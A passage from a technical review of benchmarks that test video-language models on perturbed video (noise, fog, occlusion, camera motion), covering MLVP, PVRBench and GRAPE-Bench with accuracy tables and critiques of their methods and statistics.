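| Temporal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

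Noise lowered accuracy the most in both tasks, and temporal changes lowered it the least. The model appears much more robust in question answering than in retrieval. Under noise, it kept about half its accuracy when answering questions and about a quarter in retrieval.

Guessing accounts for some of that difference. A random ranking of 1,000 clips puts the right one in the top five 0.5% of the time, while a random choice among a few options is right far more often, so the perturbed score on the few-option task cannot fall as far. Schiappa and colleagues report only relative robustness for this experiment, not the clean and perturbed accuracies, so readers cannot calculate how much of the margin above chance was lost.

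Pre-training made the model more robust to perturbed video, but not to every kind of perturbed text. With perturbed video, the zero-shot version was the most robust in all five groups and the from-scratch version the least. With perturbed text, the zero-shot version was typically the least robust. Swapping words in the text gave scores of 0.94 from scratch, 0.89 zero-shot and 0.95 after fine-tuning. Changes of gender hardly mattered, with scores of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 in the same order.

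### MLVP

According to Zhang and colleagues, the code and data for the 2022 benchmarks are no longer accessible, so nobody can run newer models on exactly the same clips. Their replacement, MLVP, applies 12 types of perturbation at five severities to test clips from five datasets. Its video tests reverse the direction of the search, so the model receives a perturbed video and must rank the correct caption first among clean captions.

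MLVP's motion blur is stronger in faster regions because it follows motion vectors, which record how far and in which direction each region has moved between frames. At severity 1, the base length of the smear is 5 pixels in slow regions and 9 in fast ones. At severity 5, it is 13 and 25. If a cyclist passes a parked car, the cyclist blurs much more than the car, as in real footage from a steady camera. This makes a question about the cyclist's jacket harder but hardly affects one about the car's colour.

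The defocus effect uses the same vectors and doubles the blur radius in fast regions. This is less natural, because real defocus depends on an object's distance from the plane of focus, not its speed. The result could still look like footage in which autofocus has lost a moving subject.

To simulate occlusion, MLVP finds the main object using the captioning and detection steps explained earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes the caption, and OWLv2 searches the frames. MLVP then covers part of the object, from 30% of its area at severity 1 to 80% at severity 5.

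A patch placed over the main object hides far more of it than a randomly placed patch of the same size. If the object fills a tenth of the frame, a patch covering 8% of the frame can hide 80% of the object, while the same patch in a random position would hide about 8% of it on average. But the method depends on Qwen2.5-VL's caption. If the caption describes the singer and a question is about the drummer, the patch covers the wrong person.

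The results below are for MSRVTT clips. CLIP4Clip and X-Pool are retrieval models built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Each figure is the percentage of videos for which the model ranked the right caption first.

| Perturbation | CLIP4Clip, severity 1 | CLIP4Clip, severity 3 | CLIP4Clip, severity 5 | X-Pool, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 38.3 | 27.1 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
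| Impulse noise | 26.8 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Fog | 38.3 | 35.2 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| Snow | 29.6 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 39.0 | 36.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| H.264 compression | 42.0 | 40.7 | 26.2 | 28.8 |
| Motion blur | 39.2 | 34.0 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| Defocus | 32.3 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Main object covered | 34.9 | 29.2 | 22.5 | 30.2 |
| Artistic style transfer | 28.6 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
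| Inserted event | 37.6 | 30.1 | 22.2 | 30.3 |
| Trimmed and reordered video | 39.0 | 36.4 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Average | 35.5 | 28.4 | 17.0 | 20.0 |

These figures start from severity 1, so they understate the loss from clean video. That loss can be calculated for CLIP without fine-tuning, which ranked the right caption first for 26.5% of clean clips. At severity 5, two versions of CLIP averaged 10.7% and 12.0% across the perturbations. The average loss was about 60% or 55% of the clean score, depending on which version is the right comparison.

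Snow reduced performance more than fog did, and defocus reduced it far more than motion blur did. These rankings hold only for the chosen settings, and a higher severity label does not always mean a lower score. For example, CLIP4Clip scored 25.9% under elastic distortion at severity 2 but 36.5% at severity 3.

With four fifths of the main object covered, CLIP4Clip still found the right caption for 22.5% of the videos. The surroundings must often have been enough to identify the caption, which fits the 2022 finding about scenes. X-Pool scored 30.2%, although it was only about a point ahead under fog and motion blur. CLIP4Clip combines all its frames into one vector, while X-Pool weighs frames by their relevance to the caption, which may help when some frames show the object better than others. X-Pool was also about eight points ahead on clips with an inserted event, where giving irrelevant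 frames less weight should help.

Zhang and colleagues also perturbed the text and asked the models to find the matching video. CLIP4Clip averaged 31.4%, well above its 17.0% for perturbed video at severity 5. This agrees with the 2022 study's first finding, but the average again depends on which perturbations are included. Inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting characters at the highest severity lowered the score to between 11% and 16%, below its score under the densest fog.

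### From retrieval to question answering

A question about a video may depend on one detail, even when the gist is enough for retrieval. If a video shows a man cooking pasta in a kitchen, the outline of a person at a stove may be enough for a model to pick the right caption in simulated fog. But to tell whether he added the salt before or after the pasta, the model has to see a small object that is visible for perhaps a second. Fog could hide it and make the question impossible to answer, even if retrieval still works.

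Retrieval can also exaggerate a loss. If the collection contains captions of three other kitchen scenes, slight blur may push the right caption from first place to second, which counts as a complete failure. A multiple-choice question about the same clip might offer pasta, a bicycle, a dog and a piano as answers, and the model would still get it right because they are so different. The loss in question answering could therefore be larger or smaller than a 50% loss in retrieval.

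Part of the loss in retrieval comes from how captions are ranked. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations worsen "hubness", in which a few captions become the top match for a large share of the videos. Lowering the scores of these captions raised CLIP4Clip's average over six perturbations from 18.2% to 24.8%, without further training or any improvement to the picture. Their full method, which also adjusts the model during the test, raised the average over all 12 perturbations from 17.0% to 26.2%. Not all of this gain is recovery from the perturbations, because the full method also raised CLIP's score on clean clips from 26.5% to 35.4%. This part of the loss has no direct counterpart in questions with four options, because they have no large collection of captions in which hubs could form.

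The order in which perturbations hurt a model may carry over from retrieval to question answering better than the size of the loss does. VideoCLIP's results support this, since noise did the most damage and temporal changes the least in both tasks. However, its question-answering test was similar to retrieval. A stronger check would test one model on the same perturbed clips, using both captions and questions about small details.

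## PVRBench: navigation and spatial questions on perturbed video

The questions in PVRBench are about details that a caption search usually doesn't need, such as which way a drone should turn next or how far away a chair is. He et al. published it in March 2026 together with ROVA, a method for training models on perturbed video. Its clips are embodied video, footage from the viewpoint of a moving agent such as a drone, a robot or a person carrying a camera. In one example from the paper, the right answer is to go ahead, but Qwen2.5-VL chooses a left turn when something blocks part of the view and a right turn in fog.

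### Drone flights and indoor scans

He and colleagues took their videos and questions from two existing tests. The larger, UrbanVideo-Bench, has 1,547 clips from drones flying through cities. Some show real flights over Shenzhen and Zhaoqing in southern China. The others come from two simulators built on the Unreal game engine, so part of the clean video is computer-generated, though the paper does not report how much. The clips last between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, with a median of 52 seconds.

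VSI-Bench, which the paper also calls VisBench, adds 288 videos of rooms from three collections of indoor scans. Living rooms, bedrooms and kitchens make up about 60% of them.

The drone questions cover 16 tasks, grouped into recall, perception, reasoning and navigation. The model might have to recall where the flight began or reason about why the drone made a certain movement. Three tasks account for 54% of the drone questions: choosing the next control action, locating a landmark relative to the drone, and judging how far along its route the drone has come. The indoor questions are about sizes, distances, directions, counts, routes and the order in which objects appear.

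He and colleagues count 27 tasks, 16 outdoors and 11 indoors. But their table of indoor tasks lists only ten, whose shares add up to 100%, and three of the ten are the same kind of direction question at different levels of difficulty. The 27 are mostly kinds of question about the same flights and rooms, though the paper's introduction and the project website call them "scene categories". The number is therefore a poor measure of the variety of places.

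### Twelve perturbations with fixed masks

PVRBench has 12 types of perturbation in four families:

- lighting: dusk, night, overexposure and shadow
- camera motion: translation, zoom and rotation
- occlusion: static and dynamic
- weather: fog, rain and snow

The software generates a mask for each video once and reuses it for every model. The mask maps where and how strongly the perturbation acts in each frame. Because all models receive the same perturbed clip, one cannot score higher than another because of lighter rain, for example. ROVA's training instead draws new masks at random each time, so that the model does not memorise them.

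According to the paper, the masks also depend on what the video shows. The software takes account of depth and the position and movement of objects, and it puts obstructions at plausible places in the foreground. One of the paper's examples is rain on a windscreen in driving scenes, although neither source test consists of driving footage.

The documentation that He and colleagues released with their code describes the perturbations more simply. Occlusion consists of randomly placed blocks, with settings for the share of the frame they cover and the mean and spread of their size. The weather options are light rain, heavy rain, storm, snow and hail, with no fog. The documentation mainly covers training, so the team may have made the benchmark clips with different software or settings. The difference matters most for occlusion, because a foreground obstruction is more likely than a random block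 to hide a landmark.

For navigation and spatial questions in particular, simulated camera motion may change which answer the frames support, while the reference answer stays the same. Many of the drone questions ask how the drone is moving, and a gradual simulated zoom looks much like flying forward. Indoors, enlarging the picture by 5% makes every object look about 5% closer. A model that reads the perturbed frames accurately could therefore be marked wrong. Whether this happens often depends on the strength of the simulated motion, which the paper does not report.

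### How 1,835 clips became more than 9,000

PVRBench has more than 9,000 clips, but its two source tests have only 1,835 between them, and the paper does not explain the difference. Judging from the arithmetic, each clip most likely comes in five versions, one clean and one for each family of perturbation, which would make 9,175. A version for each of the 12 perturbation types would make more than 22,000 clips, and a single perturbed copy of each clip would make 3,670 including the originals.

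The number of questions does not settle the matter. PVRBench has about 51,000, which would mean about 10,200 original questions if each has five versions. The paper's comparison table lists about 9,000 for the two sources, but it also gives VSI-Bench 500 videos where the appendix gives 288, so it is a poor check. The Hugging Face page for He and colleagues' paper did not link to a dataset in which readers could count the versions.

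If the inference is right, the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests, because five versions of a flight contain the same buildings and questions. Each clip would also have only one kind of weather, either fog, rain or snow, so the effects of fog and snow could not be compared on the same footage. The paper reports results only by family, which avoids that comparison but also hides any large difference within a family.

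The paper does not say whether PVRBench also applies weather effects to indoor clips. If it does, part of the weather score reflects unrealistic conditions. Smoke or steam can make a room look foggy, but a robot is unlikely to encounter snow indoors.

### Accuracy by family

He and colleagues tested 16 models without ROVA training. The table shows nine of them, each given 32 frames per clip. GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are commercial models. Video-R1 and Embodied-R are open models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, and the rest are general open models. The labels 7B to 72B give parameters in billions. All figures except the drops are accuracies in per cent, and "average" is the mean of the four families.

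| Model | Clean | Lighting | Occlusion | Camera motion | Weather | Average | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62 | 57 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 55 | 7 points | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 54 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 8 points | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 45 | 41 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 9 points | 17% |
| Video-R1 7B | 51 | 43 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 41 | 10 points | 20% |
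| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57 | 48 | 41 | 44 | 47 | 45 | 12 points | 21% |
| Embodied-R 7B | 54 | 45 | 38 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 12 points | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL 13B | 53 | 43 | 35 | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 points | 25% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 46 | 31 | 26 | 32 | 33 | 31 | 15 points | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51 | 35 | 28 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 18 points | 35% |

The "up to 35%" in the paper's abstract is the relative drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the largest among the 16 models. The commercial models' accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points, a relative drop of 11% to 17%. The paper rounds accuracies to whole percentage points, so the one-point difference between the drops for Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-4o may be mostly due to rounding.

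Video-R1 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both scored 51% on clean video, but on perturbed video Video-R1 scored 41% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33%. Video-R1 is therefore more robust by any of the measures, and accuracy on clean video is a poor predictor of accuracy in bad conditions. Moving from the 7B to the 72B version reduced the loss from 18 points to 12 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 10 to 9 for Video-R1.

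Of the four families, occlusion gave the lowest accuracy for all 16 models, which lost between 10 and 23 points compared with clean video. As in the earlier tests, the ranking depends on how strong each effect is, which the paper does not report. Occlusion is also the family most likely to remove the evidence altogether, because an opaque block hides even a landmark's outline, which may still be visible in the dark.

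Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy under all four perturbation families rose as the number of frames increased from 16 to 64. Sampling 32 frames gives one about every 1.6 seconds for a clip of median length and one about every 19 seconds for a ten-minute flight, so a brief obstruction can easily fall between two frames. Extra frames often raise accuracy on clean video too, so the higher accuracy on perturbed video is not by itself evidence of greater robustness.

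The published figures are inconsistent in two places. The paper's main results give Qwen2.5-VL-7B 51% on clean video, but a later table on training efficiency gives its original accuracy as 43%. If 43% were the right baseline for the same test, accuracy would drop by 10 points (23% in relative terms) instead of 18 (35%). The later table may cover a different set of questions, but the paper does not specify this. The project website also appears to print GPT-4o's scores one column out of place, which makes lighting look like its worst condition. The table above uses the paper's main results.

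Developers have since released newer generations of all these models, so the scores show how much such systems varied but don't estimate how much a current model's score would drop on perturbed video.

### The reasoning scores

A model may answer wrongly because it failed to see the landmark, or because it saw it and drew the wrong conclusion. He and colleagues designed PVRBench partly to tell these failures apart, so they also score the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. GPT-4o rates this reasoning from 0 to 5 on each of five qualities: fragility, consistency, belief, recovery and attention. A higher score is better for every quality except fragility, which the reported average leaves out.

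The average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 3.41 on clean video to 2.55 on perturbed video, a relative drop of 25%. Gemini-3-Pro fell from 3.91 to 3.52, or 10%. The largest relative drop was 28%, for two older open models, VideoLLaMA2 and VideoChat2.

The paper does not define the five qualities, so it is hard to tell what these numbers measure. According to the paper, the judge considers coherence, awareness of the perturbation and grounding in evidence, but the template it refers readers to is for ROVA's training. There, the judge compares two pieces of reasoning and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the template does not explain the difference between a 2 and a 3 for "belief". The clean average apparently includes recovery too, although a clean video contains no perturbation to recover from.

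Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-4o, is also one of the models under test, so it scores its own reasoning as well as the other models'. He et al. report no comparison between its scores on this benchmark and human scores.

The reasoning scores also add little information beyond accuracy. Across the 16 models, the correlation between accuracy on perturbed video and the average reasoning score, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Better reasoning may produce more right answers, but GPT-4o may also give higher marks to reasoning that is fluent or reaches a plausible answer, and the correlation would look the same. Either way, scores that track accuracy this closely can't be used to tell whether a model has trouble perceiving the video or reasoning about it.

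A more direct test would be to replace the perturbed video with an accurate written description of the clean scene and ask the model the same question. If it then answered correctly, its original error probably came from misperceiving the video rather than from faulty reasoning. He and colleagues did not report such a test.

### What the mask formula can and cannot do

The paper writes a perturbation as a multiplication. If *f* is the value of a pixel, the new value is

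*f*′ = *f* · *P*, where *P* = *B* · *C*

*B* is 1 where the perturbation applies and 0 elsewhere. *C*, between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the effect at each pixel.

This formula does the reverse of what it should. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.6 becomes 0, or black, outside a shadow, where *B* is 0 and the pixel should not change. Inside a shadow, the same pixel becomes 0.48 if the shadow's strength is 0.8 and 0.12 if the strength is 0.2, so the fainter shadow darkens it more. Defining *P* as 1 − *B* · *C* would correct both errors. The pixel would then stay at 0.6 outside the shadow and fall to 0.48 in the faint shadow and 0.12 in the deep one.

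Even the corrected formula can only darken pixels in place, which is not enough for most of the 12 types.

| Perturbation | What must happen to the pixels | Can the corrected formula do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk, night, shadow | They become darker | Yes |
| Static and dynamic occlusion | Another object replaces them | Only if the object is black |
| Overexposure | They become brighter | No |
| Translation, zoom, rotation | They move to another position | No |
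| Fog | They shift towards a pale colour | No, if they start out darker than the fog |
| Rain, snow | Pale streaks or flakes cover some of them | No |

The formula therefore covers at most five of the 12 types. The software must do more, since its documentation lists separate settings for the range of the zoom, the smoothness of the shake, and the density, size and speed of rain or snow particles. The formula is probably a faulty summary of working software, so its errors do not by themselves make the accuracies wrong, but nobody could use it to recreate the PVRBench clips.

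### Whether the benchmark clips are shuffled

Another of the paper's equations raises a more serious doubt. It defines the perturbed video as

*f*′ₜ = *f*_π(*t*) · *P*ₜ

Here π is a random reordering of the frames. If a video has four frames, the perturbed version might show them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The masks keep their original order, so fog would drift smoothly across a scene that jumps back and forth in time. A mask placed over a moving car would often miss the car, because the frame underneath would come from a different moment.

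This equation appears in the description of ROVA's training, which includes shuffling. The code's documentation also treats temporal corruption as a training setting. But He and colleagues refer back to the same equation when they explain how they perturbed the benchmark clips. They also describe the benchmark's perturbations as coherent over time, which would be an odd description of shuffled video. They probably used the masks without the shuffling, though they don't state this.

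Shuffling the benchmark clips would remove the evidence needed to answer some questions, whatever the weather or light. About 11% of the indoor questions are about the order in which objects appeared. Outdoors, a model could no longer identify where a flight began or what the drone did after a turn. The measured drop would then combine the effects of fog or darkness and of losing the order of events.

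The results do not rule this out. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 16 points under lighting, its mildest family, and 7 more under occlusion. Either a cause common to all four families, such as shuffling, or four perturbations of similar strength would produce that pattern. Xiao and colleagues found that shuffling barely changed most models' accuracy, which suggests that it would not explain a 16-point loss, but they used other models and questions. Running the models on shuffled but otherwise clean clips would measure the effect directly.

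### Severity, human scores and numerical answers

The paper gives no severity settings for the benchmark, such as how dark the night clips are, what share of the frame an obstruction covers or how far visibility extends in the fog. Each effect also has only one strength, so the results do not show whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply beyond some point. This also affects later work, because *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (He, Choi and Yoon, 2026) uses ROVA's perturbation generator on the same two source tests.

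He and colleagues report no human score either. They say that their perturbations leave the questions answerable, but they report no check of this on the benchmark. They promise an account of quality assurance in the appendix but do not provide one. They do warn that stronger perturbations made some training examples unanswerable. ROVA includes an automatic check of whether a perturbed clip still contains enough information, which they could have applied to the benchmark.

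Because the masks are fixed, every model receives the same frames, so a question that is unanswerable on a perturbed clip should be unanswerable for all of them. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy fell by only 7 points, from 62% to 55%, which puts a rough limit on how many questions became unanswerable. Suppose a model scores 25% by guessing when the evidence is gone, and the affected questions are of average difficulty. Each 1% of questions that became unanswerable would then lower Gemini's accuracy by 0.37 points, so at most about 19% can have done so. Losing the evidence for 19% of questions would lower Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, which started at 51%, by about 5 points.

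On these assumptions, at least 13 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 18 lost points come from questions that could still be answered. The guessing rate matters little, since any rate from 0 to 40% puts the loss from unanswerable questions at 3 to 6 points. The result does depend on the 51% baseline and on both models receiving equivalent frames, and it cannot separate the effects of fog, darkness and possible shuffling. Still, it is fairly good evidence that the weakest result reflects a limitation of the model and not just an impossible test. Missing evidence could account for Gemini-3-Pro's entire loss, and a human score would be needed to find out whether it does.

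It is also unclear how PVRBench scores numerical answers. About half of the indoor questions ask for a quantity, such as an object's size or distance, the number of chairs or the size of a room. If a chair is 2.0 metres away and a model answers 1.8, the answer is wrong under exact matching, right under a rule that allows 10% error, and given partial credit under some other rules. The paper describes exact matching for training rewards, and the code's documentation lists relative error among the possible training scores, but neither states the rule used to calculate the benchmark's accuracies.

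With partial credit, a fall from 51% to 33% would not necessarily mean 18 more wrong answers per hundred, because some of the fall could come from slightly less precise estimates. Numerical questions also have no fixed guessing rate, and the paper reports no score for models given the question without the video, so readers cannot calculate what share of a model's margin above chance is lost on PVRBench.

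The wording of the questions also needs checking, because some questions in the paper's case studies mention the weather. One refers to frames "captured during heavy rain", and another asks the model to plan a landing based on the direction of drifting sand. The sand question would make no sense on the clean video, and sandstorms are not among the benchmark's 12 perturbations. These examples may be demonstrations of ROVA that are separate from the benchmark. If any benchmark questions had similar wording, comparisons between clean and perturbed video would no longer use the same question.

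## GRAPE-Bench: simulated weather compared with real weather

GRAPE-Bench, published in November 2026, tests the same models in both simulated and real bad weather. PVRBench does not, so it cannot show whether a model that copes with simulated fog also copes with real fog. Jinxi He and colleagues found that some models beat others in simulated weather but lost to them in real weather. In their results, the models that did better in simulated weather were already ahead before it was added, so it does not seem to have caused these reversals.

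### The two sets of clips

The synthetic set has 10,841 samples, each a perturbed video with three questions, for a total of 32,523 questions. Every model also answers the same questions on the clean version of each video, so the test is paired.

GRAPE-Bench applies four of its twelve perturbations (rain, snow, fog and night) to driving videos, with about 750 samples per perturbation. The other eight are wet lens, glass occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, defocus, motion blur, low bitrate and bit errors. It applies these to daily-life videos from NExT-QA, STAR, EgoSchema and Video-MME, with about 980 samples per perturbation.

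The procedural renderer described earlier produces the rain, snow and night scenes. It moves raindrops and snowflakes along continuous paths and adds glare and grain at night. It has no three-dimensional model of the scene and relies on rules of thumb about what a road looks like. Separate software makes the fog, also without depth information. Glass occlusion combines soft-edged translucent patches, local blur and a tint, so it resembles a smeared window more than a solid obstruction. Each perturbation has only one strength. He and colleagues plan to release code that lets other researchers vary the strength.

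The driving videos come from *VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025), a collection of 1,000 dashcam recordings of crashes and near-crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. By Kim and colleagues' count, these "clean" videos include 61 that show rain, 108 that show snow, and 127 shot at night. The renderer may therefore have added rain to a snowy street or darkened a street that was already dark.

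The real set has 572 driving clips: 190 in rain, 109 in snow, 153 at night, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions. They come from general driving collections, including BDD100K, DrivingDojo and Boreas. Most last no more than 15 or 30 seconds. The fog group includes haze, and the paper does not report how far the driver could see in any of the clips.

| | Simulated driving set | Real set |
|---|---|---|
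| Footage | Crashes and near-crashes | General driving |
| Videos | 3,000 perturbed samples | 572 clips |
| Questions | 9,000 | 1,716 |
| Who wrote the questions | Software, from frames of the clean video | People, from the degraded footage, sometimes starting from an AI draft |
| Clean version of the same clip | Yes | No |

### Three levels of question

Each video has one question at each of three levels. L1 questions are about basic judgements of an obvious object or event, L2 questions are about a particular property, movement or relation, and L3 questions require several pieces of evidence. For one rainy clip, the L1 question is whether the car carrying the camera stopped for a red light. The L2 question is how a two-wheeler moved relative to its original lane. The L3 question is how many vehicles were queued on the left at the start, and 90% of the models got it wrong.

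The levels describe what the question writers intended, and accuracy does not always fall as the level rises. On the real set as a whole, 23 of 24 open-weight models did best at L1 and worst at L3. But in real fog, 11 of the 24 did better at L3 than at L2.

Software wrote and checked the synthetic questions. It checked that the options were distinct and well formed, that the three questions in each group did not repeat each other, and that each reference answer matched sampled frames. It also tested whether a language model could answer the question from general knowledge, and whether the wrong options would look plausible to someone who had not seen the video. Groups that failed were rewritten and checked again. Of the 10,841 groups, 10,818 eventually passed the automatic checks, and people reviewed only the other 23.

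The general-knowledge test matters because questions about crash videos are often predictable. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tested four models on the original VRU-Accident questions. The models averaged 62.6% with the video and 46.9% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. GRAPE-Bench uses new questions, so these figures do not apply to it. But its general-knowledge test gave the language model only the question, while Korkut and colleagues also supplied the options. The test would therefore miss clues in the options, which only the plausibility check could catch. He and colleagues do not report accuracy on GRAPE-Bench without the video, which would show how well the two checks worked.

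The paper describes no checks of the perturbed videos. The software compares the answers with the clean video, so it cannot detect when a smear hides the evidence. Adding snow could also make a reference answer wrong, for example if the question asks about the weather or the road surface.

For the real set, annotators stepped through the degraded footage frame by frame and dropped unsuitable clips. They could also end a clip early, so that a question covered only the first few seconds. A person had therefore found the answer in the footage the models received. The real questions are thus more likely to be answerable than the simulated ones, but the worst footage may have been left out. The paper gives no human score for either set.

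### Which questions matter for safety

He and colleagues divided the questions into levels partly because the hardest question about a scene may not be the most important one for a driver. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rate the safety relevance of all 1,716 real-set questions from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 73.0 for L1, 64.9 for L2 and 51.5 for L3. The question about the queued vehicles scored 38.

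They then repeated the ratings with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Its scores were higher, at 85.5, 80.1 and 63.4, but it put the questions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Both models rated the L1 question above the L3 question for about 70% of the clips.

The agreement shows that the ratings do not depend much on which of these two models gives them, but the ratings could still be wrong, since both models may share the same assumptions about driving. Both received only the text of the question and its options. The paper does not compare the ratings with human judgements or accident data.

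A model can have a higher overall score than another and still do worse on the basic questions. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 85.4% on the real set, compared with 83.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On the basic questions (L1), Kimi K3 scored 86.7% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 89.5%. That gap is only 16 of 572 questions, so it could be partly chance.

### Losses under simulated conditions

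The table gives mean results for 23 open-weight models. The last column is calculated from the published means, with 25% as the guessing rate.

| Perturbation | Footage | Clean | Perturbed | Mean drop (points) | Range over models | Above-chance margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass occlusion | Daily life | 80.8% | 60.6% | 20.1 | 15.3–24.2 | 36% |
| Defocus | Daily life | 81.6% | 67.5% | 14.1 | 10.8–19.4 | 25% |
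| Low bitrate | Daily life | 80.6% | 69.6% | 11.0 | 8.0–14.7 | 20% |
| Wet lens | Daily life | 82.1% | 71.5% | 10.6 | 7.7–12.7 | 19% |
| Underexposure | Daily life | 80.7% | 71.1% | 9.6 | 6.5–14.8 | 17% |
| Snow | Driving | 70.9% | 61.4% | 9.5 | 6.4–11.9 | 21% |
| Rain | Driving | 72.0% | 63.2% | 8.9 | 6.1–12.0 | 19% |
| Fog | Driving | 72.3% | 63.6% | 8.7 | 5.0–12.6 | 18% |
| Motion blur | Daily life | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 | 4.5–9.9 | 13% |
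| Night | Driving | 72.1% | 65.7% | 6.4 | 4.5–9.4 | 14% |
| Overexposure | Daily life | 81.6% | 75.9% | 5.7 | 4.3–7.0 | 10% |
| Bit errors | Daily life | 80.7% | 76.4% | 4.4 | 2.9–6.4 | 8% |

The order of the rows depends on the chosen strengths, as in the earlier benchmarks, so it is not a general ranking of how harmful these conditions are. He and colleagues also applied each perturbation to a different group of videos and questions. The order also changes with the measure used. Snow ranks sixth by points lost but third by the share of the above-chance margin lost, because accuracy on the driving clips was lower to begin with.

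Glass occlusion stands out under either measure, causing the largest drop for all 23 models. Occlusion also gave the lowest accuracy for all 16 models on PVRBench. The reasoning applied earlier to PVRBench gives a rough limit on how much of the loss from glass occlusion was unavoidable. Qwen3.6-27B lost the least, falling from 89.5% to 74.2%. If missing evidence caused that entire loss, about 24% of the questions had become unanswerable. The same share would account for about 12 of the 24 points lost by VideoLLaMA3, the model that lost the most. At least half of its loss would then come from failing to use evidence that was still there. This assumes that both models received equally informative frames, which is doubtful because they used different sampling settings.

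Dark footage cost more than bright footage, by 9.6 points to 5.7, a difference that PVRBench's single lighting score would hide.

### Why the basic questions lost most

The mean drop was largest at L1 for 11 of the 12 perturbations, and smallest at L3 for all 12. Under glass occlusion, accuracy fell by 27.1 points at L1 and 14.0 at L3. Bad visibility might seem to harm simple perception most.

He and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because models do better on L1 questions in clean video, so their accuracy can fall further. If rain hid the evidence for a fifth of the questions at every level, and models guessed the answers to those with 25% accuracy, a level with 85% clean accuracy would lose 12 points and one with 62% would lose about 7. Simulated rain produced almost exactly these drops.

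Dividing each drop by the margin above chance makes the comparison fairer. The figures below are calculated from the published results for the driving clips.

| Condition | L1 clean | L1 drop (points) | L1 margin lost | L3 clean | L3 drop (points) | L3 margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 85.5% | 12.2 | 20% | 62.5% | 7.0 | 19% |
| Fog | 85.1% | 11.4 | 19% | 62.9% | 7.2 | 19% |
| Snow | 83.0% | 13.9 | 24% | 61.4% | 6.7 | 18% |
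| Night | 84.4% | 7.5 | 13% | 63.7% | 5.7 | 15% |

The difference between the levels almost disappears in rain and fog. Snow still does more harm at L1, and night does slightly more at L3. Higher clean accuracy therefore explains most, but not all, of the pattern on the driving clips. The larger drop at L1 still matters in practice because the extra errors are on the questions rated most relevant to safety.

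### What model size changed

The average drop in accuracy across all the synthetic questions ranged from 7.8 points for Qwen3.6-27B to 11.4 for VideoLLaMA3, a narrow range for models whose accuracy on perturbed video ran from 55% to 80%.

Qwen3.5 comes in five sizes, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, which makes it the best test of size alone.

| Qwen3.5 size | Clean | Perturbed | Drop (points) | Above-chance margin lost | Real set |
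|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 66.4% | 56.0% | 10.4 | 25% | 65.7% |
| 2B | 75.1% | 63.8% | 11.3 | 23% | 72.4% |
| 4B | 80.9% | 70.7% | 10.2 | 18% | 75.7% |
| 9B | 84.0% | 74.6% | 9.4 | 16% | 76.7% |
| 27B | 88.2% | 80.3% | 7.9 | 12% | 82.2% |

Accuracy rose with model size in all three conditions. He and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not consistently lose less accuracy, since the drop grew between 0.8B and 2B and shrank only slowly after that. But the share of the margin lost fell at every step, until it had halved. It also fell with size in the other four families tested at more than one size. By this measure, larger models of the same design were more robust, even where their losses in points barely changed.

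Among models of different designs, the larger one is not always more robust. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, but it lost more accuracy than two of the 27B models and was less accurate than both on perturbed video.

### Scores on real footage

On the real set, He and colleagues also tested Kimi K3 and six commercial models. The table shows six of the 30 results.

| Model | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | All |
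|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 81.9% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.6% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 90.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.1% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 62.8% |

The scores for single conditions rest on few questions. The fog group has 300. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is

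√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 80% and *n* at 300, the standard error is 2.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way. But the questions are not independent, because each clip has three. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the group would hold only 100 separate results and the margin would be nearly 8 points. The true margin lies between these two values.

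In fog, GPT-5.6 Sol answers only three more questions correctly than Kimi K3, far too few to show which model is better. Over all 1,716 questions, a model that scores 85% has a margin of error of at least 1.7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, and its 2.4-point lead over Kimi K3 is borderline.

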